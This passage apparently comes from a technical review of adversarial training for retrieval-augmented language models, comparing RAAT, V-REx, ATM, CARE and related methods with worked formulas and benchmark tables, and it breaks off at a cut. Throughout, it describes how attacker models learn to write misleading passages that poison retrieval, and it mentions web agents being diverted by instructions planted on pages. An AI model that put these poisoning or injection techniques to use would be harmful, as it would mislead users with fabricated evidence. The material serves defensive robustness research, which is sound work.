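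Their training procedure is more gradual than RAAT's. It keeps a weight for each group and slowly raises the weights of groups with high losses. They found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the worst average loss at every step, was unstable under some settings. RAAT also picks only the highest loss, but with less risk of error, because it compares four exact losses for one question instead of estimating group averages from small samples.

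### Relation to the variance penalty

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose a closer relative of RAAT's penalty. Their method, V-REx, divides the training data into environments and penalises differences between the average losses in each:

V-REx loss = β × Var(R₁, …, Rₘ) + Σ Rₑ

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, Var is the variance of the m averages, and β controls how strongly training evens them out. With β = 0, the formula is the ordinary sum of losses. RAAT's penalty depends only on the largest and smallest losses, while the variance depends on the losses in every environment.

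The next table shows how much weight each method would give the four Beckham losses if they were averages for whole environments. The group DRO column starts from equal weights, multiplies each by e raised to the corresponding loss, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The V-REx weights add up to 4 because the V-REx formula sums four losses.

| Version | Loss | RAAT | Group DRO | V-REx, β = 1 | V-REx, β = 10 |
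|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 0.20 | −0.18 | 0.16 | 0.81 | −0.88 |
| Irrelevant | 0.30 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.38 |
| Relevant | 0.70 | 0 | 0.27 | 1.06 | 1.63 |
| Counterfactual | 1.10 | 1.18 | 0.40 | 1.26 | 3.63 |

Group DRO never gives a negative weight. V-REx does when β is large enough (above about 5.3 in this example), and RAAT does whenever the losses differ.

Krueger and colleagues defend the negative weights with an experiment on coloured images of handwritten digits. The model has to separate low digits from high ones. The colour matched the correct answer 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% at test time. Group DRO reached 88.9% accuracy in training but 22.3% in the test, because the model relied on colour. V-REx reached 71.5% in training and 68.7% in the test, close to the 75% that was the best possible from shape alone. Its training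 losses had to rise because the model gave up a clue that worked in both training environments. The copying habit could play the same part in RAG as colour did here, since it also works well until the passages change.

The evidence for a benefit on less artificial data is weaker. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx within one point of ordinary training on each of four sets of image tasks. They also warn that the method can't distinguish a model that needs more training from data that are unavoidably noisy, so it can make predictions equally bad everywhere. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, object that the method lacked a theoretical basis and propose a slightly different penalty to supply one.

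*Revisiting Robust RAG* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applies V-REx to retrieval, using retrieval conditions such as gold passages, top-ranked results and noisy results as the environments. It finds that this kind of training helps stronger models less. Its tables label the method "IRM", which can mislead readers because Invariant Risk Minimization is an older method with a different penalty, based on the gradient of the loss in each environment. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes V-REx as the more stable of the two in practice.

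### An adversary that writes nothing

The main criticism of RAAT is that its "adversary" only picks from a short list of prepared passages and can't write a more convincing falsehood. If the model learns to reject the Valencia passage, RAAT can only move to another prepared version for that question. Each version also adds only one passage, while an attacker could plant several that agree. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that adversarial training strengthens a model against the types of attack it trained on. RAAT trains on only one type that contains a falsehood, a swapped answer beside a gold passage.

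The short list has practical advantages. The same work describes the search for the most harmful text as a hard combinatorial problem. Changing one word can make a passage true, ungrammatical or irrelevant, whereas a small change to a pixel leaves most of an image intact. Developers can inspect prepared passages before training starts and reuse them for another model. RAAT also avoids the instability that can arise when two models train against each other, because the passages don't change in response to the answering model.

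RAAT takes about four times as much computation per question as training on one version, and about the same as training on all four. It runs the answering model forward once for each of the four versions, where training on a single version needs one forward pass. The adaptive loss requires backward passes, which compute the gradients, only for the versions with the largest and smallest losses. But the classification loss covers all four versions, so the full method needs four backward passes as well. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so dropping the classifier would save about a third of the computation and lower the average score by half a point.

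The computation is still modest for a small dataset. Fang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four graphics processors, with prompts of at most 512 tokens. Real systems often supply five or more passages, and longer prompts would make every pass take more computation.

Selecting the largest loss also selects mistakes in the data. If a substitute answer is actually correct, the model's loss on that version may stay high, and RAAT will then keep choosing it. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this as a known problem with worst-case training, in which outliers tend to dominate the worst case. One remedy it cites, a 2021 method called DORO, discards a fraction of the examples with the highest losses. In RAG this would also discard some of the most instructive false passages, since the loss alone doesn't show whether a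 passage is faulty or merely convincing. Checking the passages before training is better where developers have the resources. Random mixing needs this check less because it doesn't single out faulty passages.

### Related methods since 2025

Researchers have recently applied worst-case training to other kinds of groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups reasoning problems by difficulty and gives more weight to the groups with the highest losses. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), on questions about European financial regulation, describes a version for preference tuning that also gives more weight to groups with high losses and corrects for group size so that small groups aren't at a disadvantage. A developer could apply either method to RAG by treating each kind of false passage as a group.

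Another option is to find the mixture of noise types using a small model. DoReMi, a 2023 method, does this for the sources of text in a language model's initial training. It runs group DRO on a small model and uses the resulting weights to train a large one. The same approach could replace RAAT's selection at every step with a fixed mixture of noise. But the weights might not carry over to the large model, because the same off-topic passages that badly hurt one model in NoiserBench slightly helped another.

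*DACL-RAG* (2025) combines extra training data with curriculum learning, which moves from easy examples to hard ones on a schedule. RAAT, by contrast, can present the hardest version of a question from the first step. DACL-RAG's robustness test replaces one of the retrieved passages with an irrelevant one or rewrites it to be false. This can remove the only gold passage, whereas RAAT's test always leaves one in place.

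Other methods try to keep answers stable when a question's wording changes. Liu and colleagues do this in retrieval, with their document-scoring model. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewards the answering model for giving similar answers to different wordings of the same question.

Its measurements show how much of the inconsistency comes from retrieval. With an untreated Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, answers to different wordings agreed 41.5% of the time when the wordings retrieved the least similar sets of passages, and 64.9% when they retrieved the most similar sets. When every wording came with identical passages, agreement stayed between 67.0% and 69.2%. The reward also improved agreement with identical passages, but a model that answered "Valencia" to every wording of the Beckham question would be perfectly consistent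 and still wrong. RAAT avoids this failure because its main term always rewards the correct answer, and its penalty on uneven losses is secondary.

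## Training an attacker model against the answering model

Zhu and colleagues replace RAAT's prepared passages with ones written by an attacker model, a second language model that learns to write harmful passages. Their system, ATM (Adversarial Tuning Multi-agent), alternates between training the two models, so the attacker can adjust its passages as the answering model improves.

The design borrows from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network produces fake images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The names can confuse readers who know GANs, because a GAN's "generator" makes the fakes, whereas Zhu and colleagues use "Generator" for the answering model, which has to resist them.

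### The training loop

The answering model starts as the chat version of Llama-2-7B, and the attacker as a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Mistral. Before training the two against each other, Zhu and colleagues fine-tune the answering model on questions with retrieved passages. They also make three extra tasks from the same data: answering from a single passage, answering with no passage, and picking out the passage that contains the answer.

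The attacker starts with only a prompt, which contains the question, a highly ranked real passage to imitate, and an instruction to act as someone who shares misinformation. Zhu and colleagues say the prompt also includes the correct answer, so that the attacker can avoid stating it, but the prompt they print has no place for that answer.

Each round of training then has five steps:

1. The attacker writes several fabricated passages for every training question.
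2. The answering model reads each fabricated passage by itself, and the system measures how unlikely this makes the correct answer.
3. For each question, the system pairs the most harmful passage with the least harmful one and trains the attacker to write more like the harmful one.
4. A script adds all the fabricated passages to the retrieved ones and shuffles the list.
5. The answering model trains on the shuffled list, with the correct answer as the target.

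The shuffling follows a fixed rule that the attacker doesn't learn. It forces the answering model to find useful information anywhere in the list.

### How the attacker learns

The attacker's reward is the answering model's perplexity on the correct answer:

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(aₜ | a₍<ₜ₎, q, d′) )

Here q is the question, d′ is one fabricated passage, aₜ is the token at position t of the correct answer, and T is the answer's length in tokens. The bracketed expression is the average loss per token, as in RAAT. A perplexity of 1 means the model assigns the correct answer a probability of 1, and higher values mean it assigns the answer a lower probability.

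Suppose the attacker writes two passages for the Beckham question:

| Fabricated passage | "Real" | "Madrid" | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Manchester United sold Beckham to LA Galaxy in 2007." | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.16 |
| "Some fans believe that Beckham secretly played for Valencia before he left Real Madrid for LA Galaxy." | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.18 |

The middle columns give invented probabilities for the two tokens of the correct answer. For the first passage, the average loss is (0.69 + 1.61)/2 = 1.15, and e^1.15 is 3.16. The first passage is therefore the preferred one in the pair. The second fails as an attack because it mentions Real Madrid, which the answering model can copy.

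Ideally, training would raise the attacker's average reward without letting its writing drift too far from where it started:

maximise E[ r(q, d′) ] − β · KL( A ‖ A₀ )

Here r is the perplexity reward, A is the attacker during training and A₀ is the attacker before training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from A₀. Without this second term, the attacker could learn to write gibberish that raises perplexity.

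Optimising this directly requires reinforcement learning, in which the attacker would keep writing new passages and receiving scores during the update. Zhu and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead, the method behind the preference tuning in Context-DPO. DPO relies on a known solution to the problem above. The best possible attacker gives each passage a probability proportional to A₀(d′) · exp(r/β), which rearranges to:

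r(q, d′) = β · log( A(d′)/A₀(d′) ) + c

The constant c is the same for every passage written for one question, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. DPO converts the difference into a probability that the preferred passage ranks above the rejected one, and trains the attacker to raise that probability. The loss is the one shown for Context-DPO, with the highest-perplexity passage as the preferred response and the lowest-perplexity passage as the rejected one. If an update makes the first Beckham passage three times as likely and the second a third as likely, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.59 with β = 0.1.

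DPO is simpler and usually more stable than reinforcement learning, but it uses only the order of the two rewards. A pair with perplexities of 3.16 and 1.18 counts as much as one with 3.16 and 3.10, where the difference may be meaningless. Developers could drop pairs with small gaps so that the attacker learns only from clear cases.

### How the answering model learns

The answering model's loss has two parts:

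loss = −Σ log p(aₜ | a₍<ₜ₎, q, D′) + α · Σ KL( Pₜ ‖ P′ₜ )

D′ is the attacked list, which is shuffled and includes the fabricated passages. The first term is the ordinary loss on the correct answer. The second is a consistency penalty, which compares the model's next-token probabilities given the original list (Pₜ) with those given the attacked list (P′ₜ). Its weight α is 0.2 by default. The two prompts have different lengths, so Zhu and colleagues pad the shorter one until the answer tokens line up.

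For a single position, the divergence is the sum of P(i) · log( P(i)/P′(i) ) over all possible tokens i. Suppose the model has these probabilities for the first word of its answer:

| List | "Real" | "Manchester" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Attacked | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The ordinary loss is −log 0.3, or 1.20. The divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.3) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.6) + 0, or 0.61, and with a weight of 0.2 it adds 0.12 to the loss. The ordinary loss depends only on the probability of "Real", while the penalty also depends on where the lost probability went.

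The penalty works best when the model already answers well from the original list. If the model wrongly answers "Manchester United" from that list, the penalty pushes its answer on the attacked list towards the same mistake, while the ordinary loss pushes it towards the correct answer. The model can also reduce this penalty, like RAAT's, by becoming less certain when there is no attack rather than by answering better under attack.

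### Scores on fabricated passages

Zhu and colleagues test each model with ten passages per question, five from the retriever and five fabricated. Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model from Mistral, writes the fabricated ones by default. The retrieved passages need not include a gold passage, so the model may have to answer some questions from memory.

The main score is subspan exact match, which gives a point if the reference answer appears anywhere in the model's reply. "Real Madrid CF" therefore earns a point. So does "Manchester United, after he left Real Madrid", which is wrong, so the score can flatter long answers. The table gives the percentages:

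| Model | Size | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 chat, no further training | 7B | 33.21 | 56.52 | 38.29 |
| RetRobust | 13B | 50.46 | 66.72 | 49.47 |
| RAAT | 7B | 49.78 | 63.99 | 46.75 |
| ATM, initial fine-tuning only | 7B | 49.73 | 66.63 | 46.75 |
| ATM, round 1 | 7B | 53.05 | 66.74 | 47.59 |
| ATM, round 2 | 7B | 57.73 | 69.33 | 48.91 |
| ATM, round 3 | 7B | 56.06 | 67.93 | 48.53 |

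Two rounds of training against the attacker raised the Natural Questions score by 8 points, but the TriviaQA and WebQuestions scores by less than 3 points each. The initial fine-tuning, which used no fabricated passages, produced larger gains on all three datasets, including 16.5 points on Natural Questions.

All three scores fell slightly in round 3. Zhu and colleagues describe this as convergence, but three rounds are too few to tell whether the scores had levelled off or begun to decline. How RAAT and ATM rank also depends on the score used. On TriviaQA, RAAT's ordinary exact match was 60.64, slightly above the 59.77 ATM reached in its best round.

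### The source of the gain

To see what the penalty contributes, Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with different weights. These are the Natural Questions scores, which start from 49.73 after the initial fine-tuning:

| Penalty weight | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 51.72 | 50.93 | 52.89 |
| 0.1 | 54.67 | 56.73 | 57.21 |
| 0.2 | 53.05 | 57.73 | 56.06 |
| 0.5 | 48.81 | 47.13 | 44.37 |

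Without the penalty, the best gain is 3.2 points instead of 8.0, so training on the attacked passages alone accounts for less than half of the full gain. The passages are still necessary, since the penalty compares answers with and without them. A penalty weight of 0.5 makes the model worse in every round, perhaps because consistency then counts too much relative to correctness. The penalty matters less on the other datasets. The best TriviaQA score without it is 68.83, half a point below the best with it, and on WebQuestions the difference is 1.6 points.

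Zhu and colleagues also removed each part of the attack in turn in round 1 and measured F1 on Natural Questions. The model scored 55.73 before the round and 58.90 after training with the full attack. Without shuffling, it reached only 56.68, a gain of about one point. Without the fabricated passages, it fell to 54.39, so further training on shuffled real passages did not help. These results suggest that the two parts work much better together.

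None of this shows that training the attacker is worthwhile. In the published algorithm, the answering model trains on passages that the attacker wrote before that round's update. The round 1 passages therefore come from an ordinary prompted chat model, much like the fabricated passages in NoiserBench. The ablation of the attack covers only this round, so it doesn't test a trained attacker either.

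Passages from the trained attacker first enter the answering model's training in round 2. In that round, the Natural Questions score rose by 4.7 points with the default penalty and fell by 0.8 without it. The rise may instead come from the answering model's extra round of training. The experiment needs a control in which the attacker stays frozen and writes fresh passages from the same prompt each round. If the answering model did as well with the frozen attacker, developers could avoid training a second 7-billion-parameter model. Zhu and colleagues used 16 high-end graphics processors and name the long training time as a limitation.

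### New questions and other writers

ATM did not see PopQA's questions in training. Its subspan score on them was 42.50 after the initial fine-tuning, then 51.42, 46.11 and 48.92 in the three rounds, compared with 48.34 for RetRobust. A developer who picked round 2 because it was best on Natural Questions would therefore have a model that scored below RetRobust on PopQA. Round 2 was the first to use the trained attacker's passages, and the score fell by more than five points. The model may have been adapting too closely to the attacker, or results may simply vary a lot between rounds. Repeated training runs would help to separate these explanations.

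Zhu and colleagues also had two other models, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B, write the fabricated passages in the test. Mixtral-8x7B comes from the same company as the attacker and may write in similar ways, so Llama3-70B, from Meta, provides a more independent test.

| Writer and dataset | RetRobust (13B) | ATM, initial | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B, Natural Questions | 58.56 | 51.52 | 53.88 | 55.92 | 57.51 |
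| Mixtral-8x22B, TriviaQA | 68.03 | 67.52 | 67.96 | 70.41 | 69.12 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, WebQuestions | 46.33 | 45.32 | 47.93 | 46.60 | 45.62 |
| Llama3-70B, Natural Questions | 52.29 | 43.32 | 47.20 | 48.21 | 49.20 |
| Llama3-70B, TriviaQA | 58.37 | 55.11 | 58.26 | 61.23 | 61.04 |
| Llama3-70B, WebQuestions | 45.31 | 44.54 | 46.36 | 46.16 | 45.23 |

On Natural Questions, ATM improved by about six points over three rounds with either writer, about as much as it did with Mixtral-8x7B. This is good evidence that the gain doesn't depend on one model's style. On WebQuestions, the gain had almost disappeared by round 3.

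On Natural Questions, RetRobust did better than every round of ATM when either Llama3-70B or Mixtral-8x22B wrote the passages, although with Mixtral-8x22B, ATM was slightly ahead on ordinary exact match (54.27 to 53.49). Zhu and colleagues acknowledge RetRobust's lead only for Llama3-70B.

These comparisons reveal little about the methods because RetRobust has nearly twice as many parameters. Its advantage may come from its size, and ATM's wins are more impressive than the scores suggest. The training data also differ. ATM used the training questions from all three datasets, whereas the recipe for RAAT uses 4,500 questions. A larger writer model also doesn't always produce a harder test. RetRobust scored eight points higher against the larger Mixtral model than against the smaller one.

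### Rewarding harm without rewarding deception

The attacker can learn from perplexity that the correct answer has become unlikely, but not what the model would say instead. Suppose the answering model hasn't memorized Beckham's last club before LA Galaxy. Given the Manchester United passage alone, it assigns "Real" a probability of 0.05 and "Manchester" 0.90. Given a passage about his children, it also assigns "Real" 0.05, but spreads the rest over dozens of clubs. If "Madrid" follows "Real" with a probability of 0.90 in both cases, both passages have a perplexity of 4.71, even though the first leads the model to a specific false answer and the second only fails to help it.

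The attacker is prompted to write related, misleading text, and the KL term keeps its writing close to what that prompt produces, so it probably won't drift all the way to unrelated passages. Still, nothing in the reward favours the falsehood. The system also scores each passage alone, although the answering model later reads it in a list that should contain a gold passage. A useless passage may look harmful alone but do no damage beside a good one. Scoring passages within the full list would fix this but would require longer prompts.

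Another option is to reward the attacker for a particular wrong answer. *RIPRAG* (2025), an attack method, trains a passage writer by reinforcement learning using only whether each poisoning attempt succeeded. This reward distinguishes misleading passages from useless ones, but if every attempt fails, it doesn't show which came closest. Perplexity can always be used to rank the passages from best to worst. A developer could combine the advantages by rewarding the probability of "Manchester United", which varies smoothly and is high only for the misleading passage.

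Zhu and colleagues publish some of the passages the attacker wrote for one question, about which character Natalie Portman played in *Star Wars*. The reference answer is Padmé Amidala. In round 1, the preferred passage mentions Queen Amidala and invents a secret second role, while the rejected passage gives the full correct name. The attacker may therefore have first learned simply to leave out the answer. The preferred passage in round 2 says that she played "Dutchess Satine Kryze", and the one in round 3 names "Padmé Naboo", which differs from the reference answer by one word.

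These later passages look more deceptive but are far from polished. The rejected passage in round 3 calls a senator "R2-D2's owner" and claims that a droid played one of the parts. A person writing a false page about Portman would probably be more coherent.

Zhu and colleagues also report that the answering model's loss on fabricated passages rose over the rounds, and take this as a sign that the attacker was getting stronger. But the answering model was changing too, and a model that has learned to rely on the useful passage in a list might become less confident when it reads a fabricated one alone. Testing the attacker from each round on the same frozen answering model would show how much the attacker had improved.

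### No match against the final attacker

ATM's test passages come from fixed outside models, so the finished answering model is never tested against the strongest attacker from its own training. The natural test is to run the answering model from each round against the attacker from each round. If the round 3 model did worse than the round 1 model against the first attacker, it would have lost an old defence while learning a new one. A tougher test would freeze the final answering model and keep training the attacker against it.

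Some newer tests let the attacker change. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) evaluates search agents, which look things up over several steps, against an attack that evolves over three rounds. It counts an attack as successful only if the agent explicitly uses a forged document as evidence, and separately scores cases where contradictions make the agent refuse to answer. An attacker cannot distinguish these two outcomes from perplexity alone.

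In the ATM experiments, as in MacNoise, the answering model could learn to recognize misleading passages by their style, because only those passages come from a chat model. Generating them with Llama instead of Mixtral doesn't rule this out, since both are chat models.

### Reinforcement learning on both sides

*Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025), a design for an AI search system, uses ATM's loop to train its answering model. In *Context-attended Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multi-step Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) introduce CARE, a method for questions that need several searches. They argue that fine-tuning on preselected noisy passages adapts too poorly to long and complicated contexts. CARE keeps ATM's alternation but changes how the passages get worse and how the answering model learns from them.

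CARE uses a reward model that judges whether the answer is accurate. Its objective can be written in outline as:

max over θ of min over C of E[ R(y) ], where y is the model's answer to the question given the passages C

R is the reward and θ stands for the answering model's weights. CARE edits the noisy passages to lower the reward. It uses "text gradients", a language model's written suggestions for changing a text, because numerical gradients can't be applied directly to words. CARE then trains the answering model by reinforcement learning to raise its reward on the edited passages. It alternates these two steps, moving from easy examples to hard ones.

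When a model searches several times, it is important to judge the final answer, because an early false passage can misdirect later searches. Suppose a user asks for the home stadium of the club that Beckham left for LA Galaxy. If a false passage leads the model to Manchester United, its next search will return an accurate article about Old Trafford, and the answer will be wrong even though the last passage is true. ATM's reward covers one passage and one answer, so it would miss harm that builds up over several searches. An accuracy reward still doesn't distinguish a model that was deceived from one that had too little information.

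Reinforcement learning also changes what the answering model practises. ATM gives it the correct answer and raises the probability of those words. With reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning and answer, and only then receives a reward. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), which concerns reasoning rather than retrieved passages, uses a common version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average:

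advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model answers an attacked Beckham question eight times, giving the correct answer, "Real Madrid", twice and the wrong answer, "Manchester United", six times. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, so training makes the reasoning behind the correct answers more likely. If all eight answers were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

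The model learns as little from an attacker that fools it every time as from one that never does, so the most harmful passage is not always the best one to train on. This is a good reason to move from easy examples to hard ones. ATM doesn't have this problem because its loss trains the model on the correct answer even when the model would never have produced it.

Ren and colleagues report that CARE outperforms other methods on multi-step questions with several kinds of noise. Testing whether the text gradients cause this improvement requires the same control that ATM lacks, training with an equal number of passages that aren't adapted to the answering model.

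### Changing the tasks as well

*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of adversarial training. If the attacker adapts but the tasks stay the same, the model stops learning from a task once it has solved it. ATM has this limitation because it reuses the same training questions in every round.

AdvSim2Real trains web agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by reading and acting on web pages. An attacker can plant an instruction on a page to divert the agent from what the user wanted. As in RAG, the agent can't simply ignore the page, because it also contains the information the agent needs. AdvSim2Real trains the agent together with an adversary that writes the planted instructions and a curriculum that supplies new tasks. The training takes place in a simulated web, and the model that simulates it stays fixed.

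The test includes attacks by a frontier model that the agent never trained against. On 150 web tasks, training raised a 4-billion-parameter agent's completion rate under this attack by 33.6% relative to the untrained agent. The completion rate also rose without attacks, and this gain carried over to a real browser. This kind of test is more convincing than ATM's fixed passages because the agent faces an actual adversary.

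The result may not extend to false facts. An order such as "send the form to this address instead" is suspicious whatever the address, because web pages shouldn't give the agent orders. A false claim such as "Beckham left Manchester United for LA Galaxy" looks like any other statement in an article, so the model needs evidence or knowledge to recognise it as false. Hashmi and colleagues' training method is a good one to follow, but someone would have to repeat the experiment with false passages to see whether it works on them.

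Self-play uses one model as both the attacker and the answering model. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), the model writes deceptive requests and learns to respond to them safely. It rewrites harmful requests and also rewrites harmless ones to look suspicious, because if every request in training were harmful, the model could succeed by refusing everything.

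The equivalent mistake in RAG is to ignore all passages, or all passages in the attacker's style. ATM discourages ignoring all passages by including retrieved ones that often contain the answer. A RAG version of the self-play method would also have the attacker rewrite some gold passages so that they looked dubious but stayed true. The model would then have to judge a passage by its claims, because the attacker's style would no longer be a reliable sign that the passage was false.

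*Adversarial Yet Cooperative* pairs a model that reasons over the retrieved documents with a verifier that criticises its logic. The reasoner can criticise the verifier in return. Training rewards the reasoning process as well as the final answer. This could help a model notice that two passages disagree about a fact, such as Beckham's club, but the method has no passage writer to produce new falsehoods for the model to practise on.

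## Whether adversarial training beats mixing in distractors

RAAT and ATM both take more compute than distractor mixing, so they are worth using only if they produce a more accurate answering model. Several direct comparisons of the methods have conflicting results, mainly because some test on deliberately false passages and others on ordinary search results.

### The gain in the RAAT experiment

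Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B in five ways. Apart from gold-only training, RetRobust and RAAT itself, they tried ordinary fine-tuning on the top two search results, whatever these contained, and ordinary fine-tuning on all four versions of every question. The last of these uses the same passages as RAAT but never looks for the worst one. The table gives F1 on 3,000 test questions, and the average also includes prompts with only a gold passage:

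| Training | Irrelevant noise | Relevant noise | Counterfactual noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold passages only | 79.33 | 73.26 | 73.08 | 76.50 |
| RetRobust | 79.25 | 74.81 | 75.46 | 77.41 |
| Top two search results | 81.09 | 75.99 | 73.10 | 77.55 |
| All four versions | 85.27 | 83.07 | 83.25 | 84.27 |
| RAAT | 86.80 | 85.14 | 86.29 | 86.35 |

RAAT averages 9.85 points more than gold-only training. Ordinary fine-tuning on all four versions gains 7.77 of those points, or 79%, so most of the improvement comes from the examples. RAAT's objective adds the other 2.08 points. The noise classifier accounts for part of that, since RAAT without it beats ordinary fine-tuning by only 1.59 points.

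The adversarial objective helps most with counterfactual noise, where RAAT leads four-version training by 3.04 points. Its average lead on exact match is 2.50 points. With 3,000 test questions, the choice of questions probably doesn't explain a gap of that size. Differences between training runs might explain it, since the paper reports only one result per method.

RetRobust, which mixes in distractors, scores almost nine points below RAAT, but the test favours RAAT. It uses the same answer swaps as RAAT's training set, while RetRobust's training included no counterfactual passages. RAAT and four-version training also used each question in four forms, for 18,000 examples instead of 4,500. The extra examples seem to have helped in general, because four-version training beat gold-only training by about five points even when the prompt contained no noise.

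Measuring how much a counterfactual passage lowers each model's own score is one way to separate resistance to noise from general skill. The drop is 7.23 points with gold-only training, 4.64 with RetRobust, 2.22 with four-version training and 0.86 with RAAT. The last two methods therefore taught the model to resist this kind of falsehood. RetRobust reduced the drop by about a third without using any false passages. Training on the top two search results barely reduced it, perhaps because every question in this dataset has at least two gold passages in the top ten, so the model seldom had to ignore anything.

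The experiment doesn't include a version of distractor mixing with four distractor prompts per question, so nobody can tell how much of the 7.77 points came from counterfactual passages and how much from more training.

### A test on ordinary search results

Ding and colleagues, whose work on the variance penalty V-REx is discussed above, got a much less favourable result for RAAT. They gave each model five retrieved passages per test question and averaged exact match over four datasets: HotpotQA (which needs several reasoning steps), Natural Questions, WebQuestions and TriviaQA.

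| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gold passage | 39.34 | 46.01 |
| Random retrieved passage | 41.07 | 48.30 |
| RAAT | 40.64 | 44.31 |
| Variance penalty | 46.72 | 46.86 |

RAAT scored lower than training on a random retrieved passage, by 0.43 points on Llama-2-7B and 3.99 on Llama-3-8B. Training on the top-ranked passage scored higher than both on Llama-3-8B, at 49.15. The variance penalty scored 5.65 points higher than random passages on Llama-2-7B but 1.44 lower on Llama-3-8B.

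On the two Llama models, the results for the variance penalty fit Ding and colleagues' conclusion that such training helps stronger models less, but the results for RAAT don't, because RAAT had no advantage on the weaker model to begin with.

RetRobust beat the variance penalty on both Qwen models, averaging 40.04 to the penalty's 37.73 on Qwen1.5-7B and 41.30 to 40.56 on the newer Qwen2.5-7B. The penalty's large lead appears on only one of the four models. It also disappeared on new kinds of questions. When Llama-2-7B was trained only on HotpotQA, the penalty beat training with random passages by 3.44 points on HotpotQA, but the two methods were within a point of each other on the other three datasets.

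Training on random passages also brought most of the improvement in the gap between the models' confidence in right and wrong answers. Ding and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the words in an answer. On HotpotQA, the untrained Llama-2-7B was about two points more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. It was 11.9 points more confident in its right answers after training on random passages, and 12.5 points more confident in them after training with the penalty. Llama-3-8B was 6.2 points more confident in its right answers before training, 12.8 points after training on random passages and 15.2 points after training with the penalty.

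Some of these differences are too small to interpret. The WebQuestions test has only 278 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 278) ≈ 0.03, or 3 points.

The other three tests each have more than 7,000 questions and a standard error of about half a point. WebQuestions is much smaller but still counts for a quarter of the average, and it causes about nine tenths of the average's sampling variance. On Llama-3-8B, random passages beat gold passages on WebQuestions by 4.32 points, or 12 questions. The standard error of the four-dataset average is about 0.8 points, so RAAT's deficit of 0.43 points on Llama-2-7B is within sampling error, while its deficit of 3.99 points on Llama-3-8B is probably real.

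The more important limitation is that the test passages are ordinary search results, with no counterfactual passages added. Few of them will support a specific wrong answer as an answer swap does, so much of RAAT's training addresses a problem that hardly occurs in this test. The result favours the simpler method for developers who worry only about search mistakes. The test doesn't measure resistance to false passages, which is the main reason to use adversarial training.

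### Model size and the choice of passage

Ding and colleagues also trained models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. These runs compare only ways of choosing the training passage. None of them uses RAAT, ATM or the variance penalty. The table gives exact match on Natural Questions:

| Model | Gold | Top-ranked | Random retrieved | RetRobust | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
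| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.32 | 18.00 | 16.27 | 17.16 | 3.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.61 | 25.53 | 24.63 | 25.01 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.08 | 29.86 | 29.34 | 29.46 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.52 | 44.35 | 43.87 | 43.19 | 2.83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.29 | 35.90 | 36.09 | 35.67 | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-70B | 39.23 | 40.39 | 40.39 | 41.49 | 2.26 |
| Llama-3-70B | 44.80 | 46.05 | 43.71 | 45.84 | 2.34 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.86 | 39.87 | 39.95 | 39.99 | 1.13 |

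The gap between the best and worst choice of passages doesn't shrink steadily with model size. It is smaller for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model than for either 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so model family seems to matter at least as much as size. The three smallest models did best with gold passages, while all five larger ones did best with one of the other choices. Small models may need clear examples to learn the task at all, while larger ones may gain more from practice with imperfect passages because they can already find an answer in a passage. However, the differences are small, and the pattern is less consistent on HotpotQA.

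A separate experiment varied how many of the three passages in each training prompt were random rather than gold. Average exact match rose from 42.01 with no random passages to 43.76 with three on Llama-2-7B, and from 45.51 to 47.01 on Llama-3-8B. However, Llama-3-8B did better when each prompt contained only one random passage (48.30) than with any of these mixtures. Developers can probably choose a reasonable mixture without much searching.

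### RetRobust, RAAT and ATM on the same models

The ATM experiments compared a 7-billion-parameter ATM model with a 13-billion-parameter RetRobust model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this size mismatch in *Stable-RAG* by applying RetRobust, RAAT and ATM to the same two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The table gives F1 and subspan match (the more lenient score from the ATM experiments), averaged over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, with five passages from each of two retrievers.

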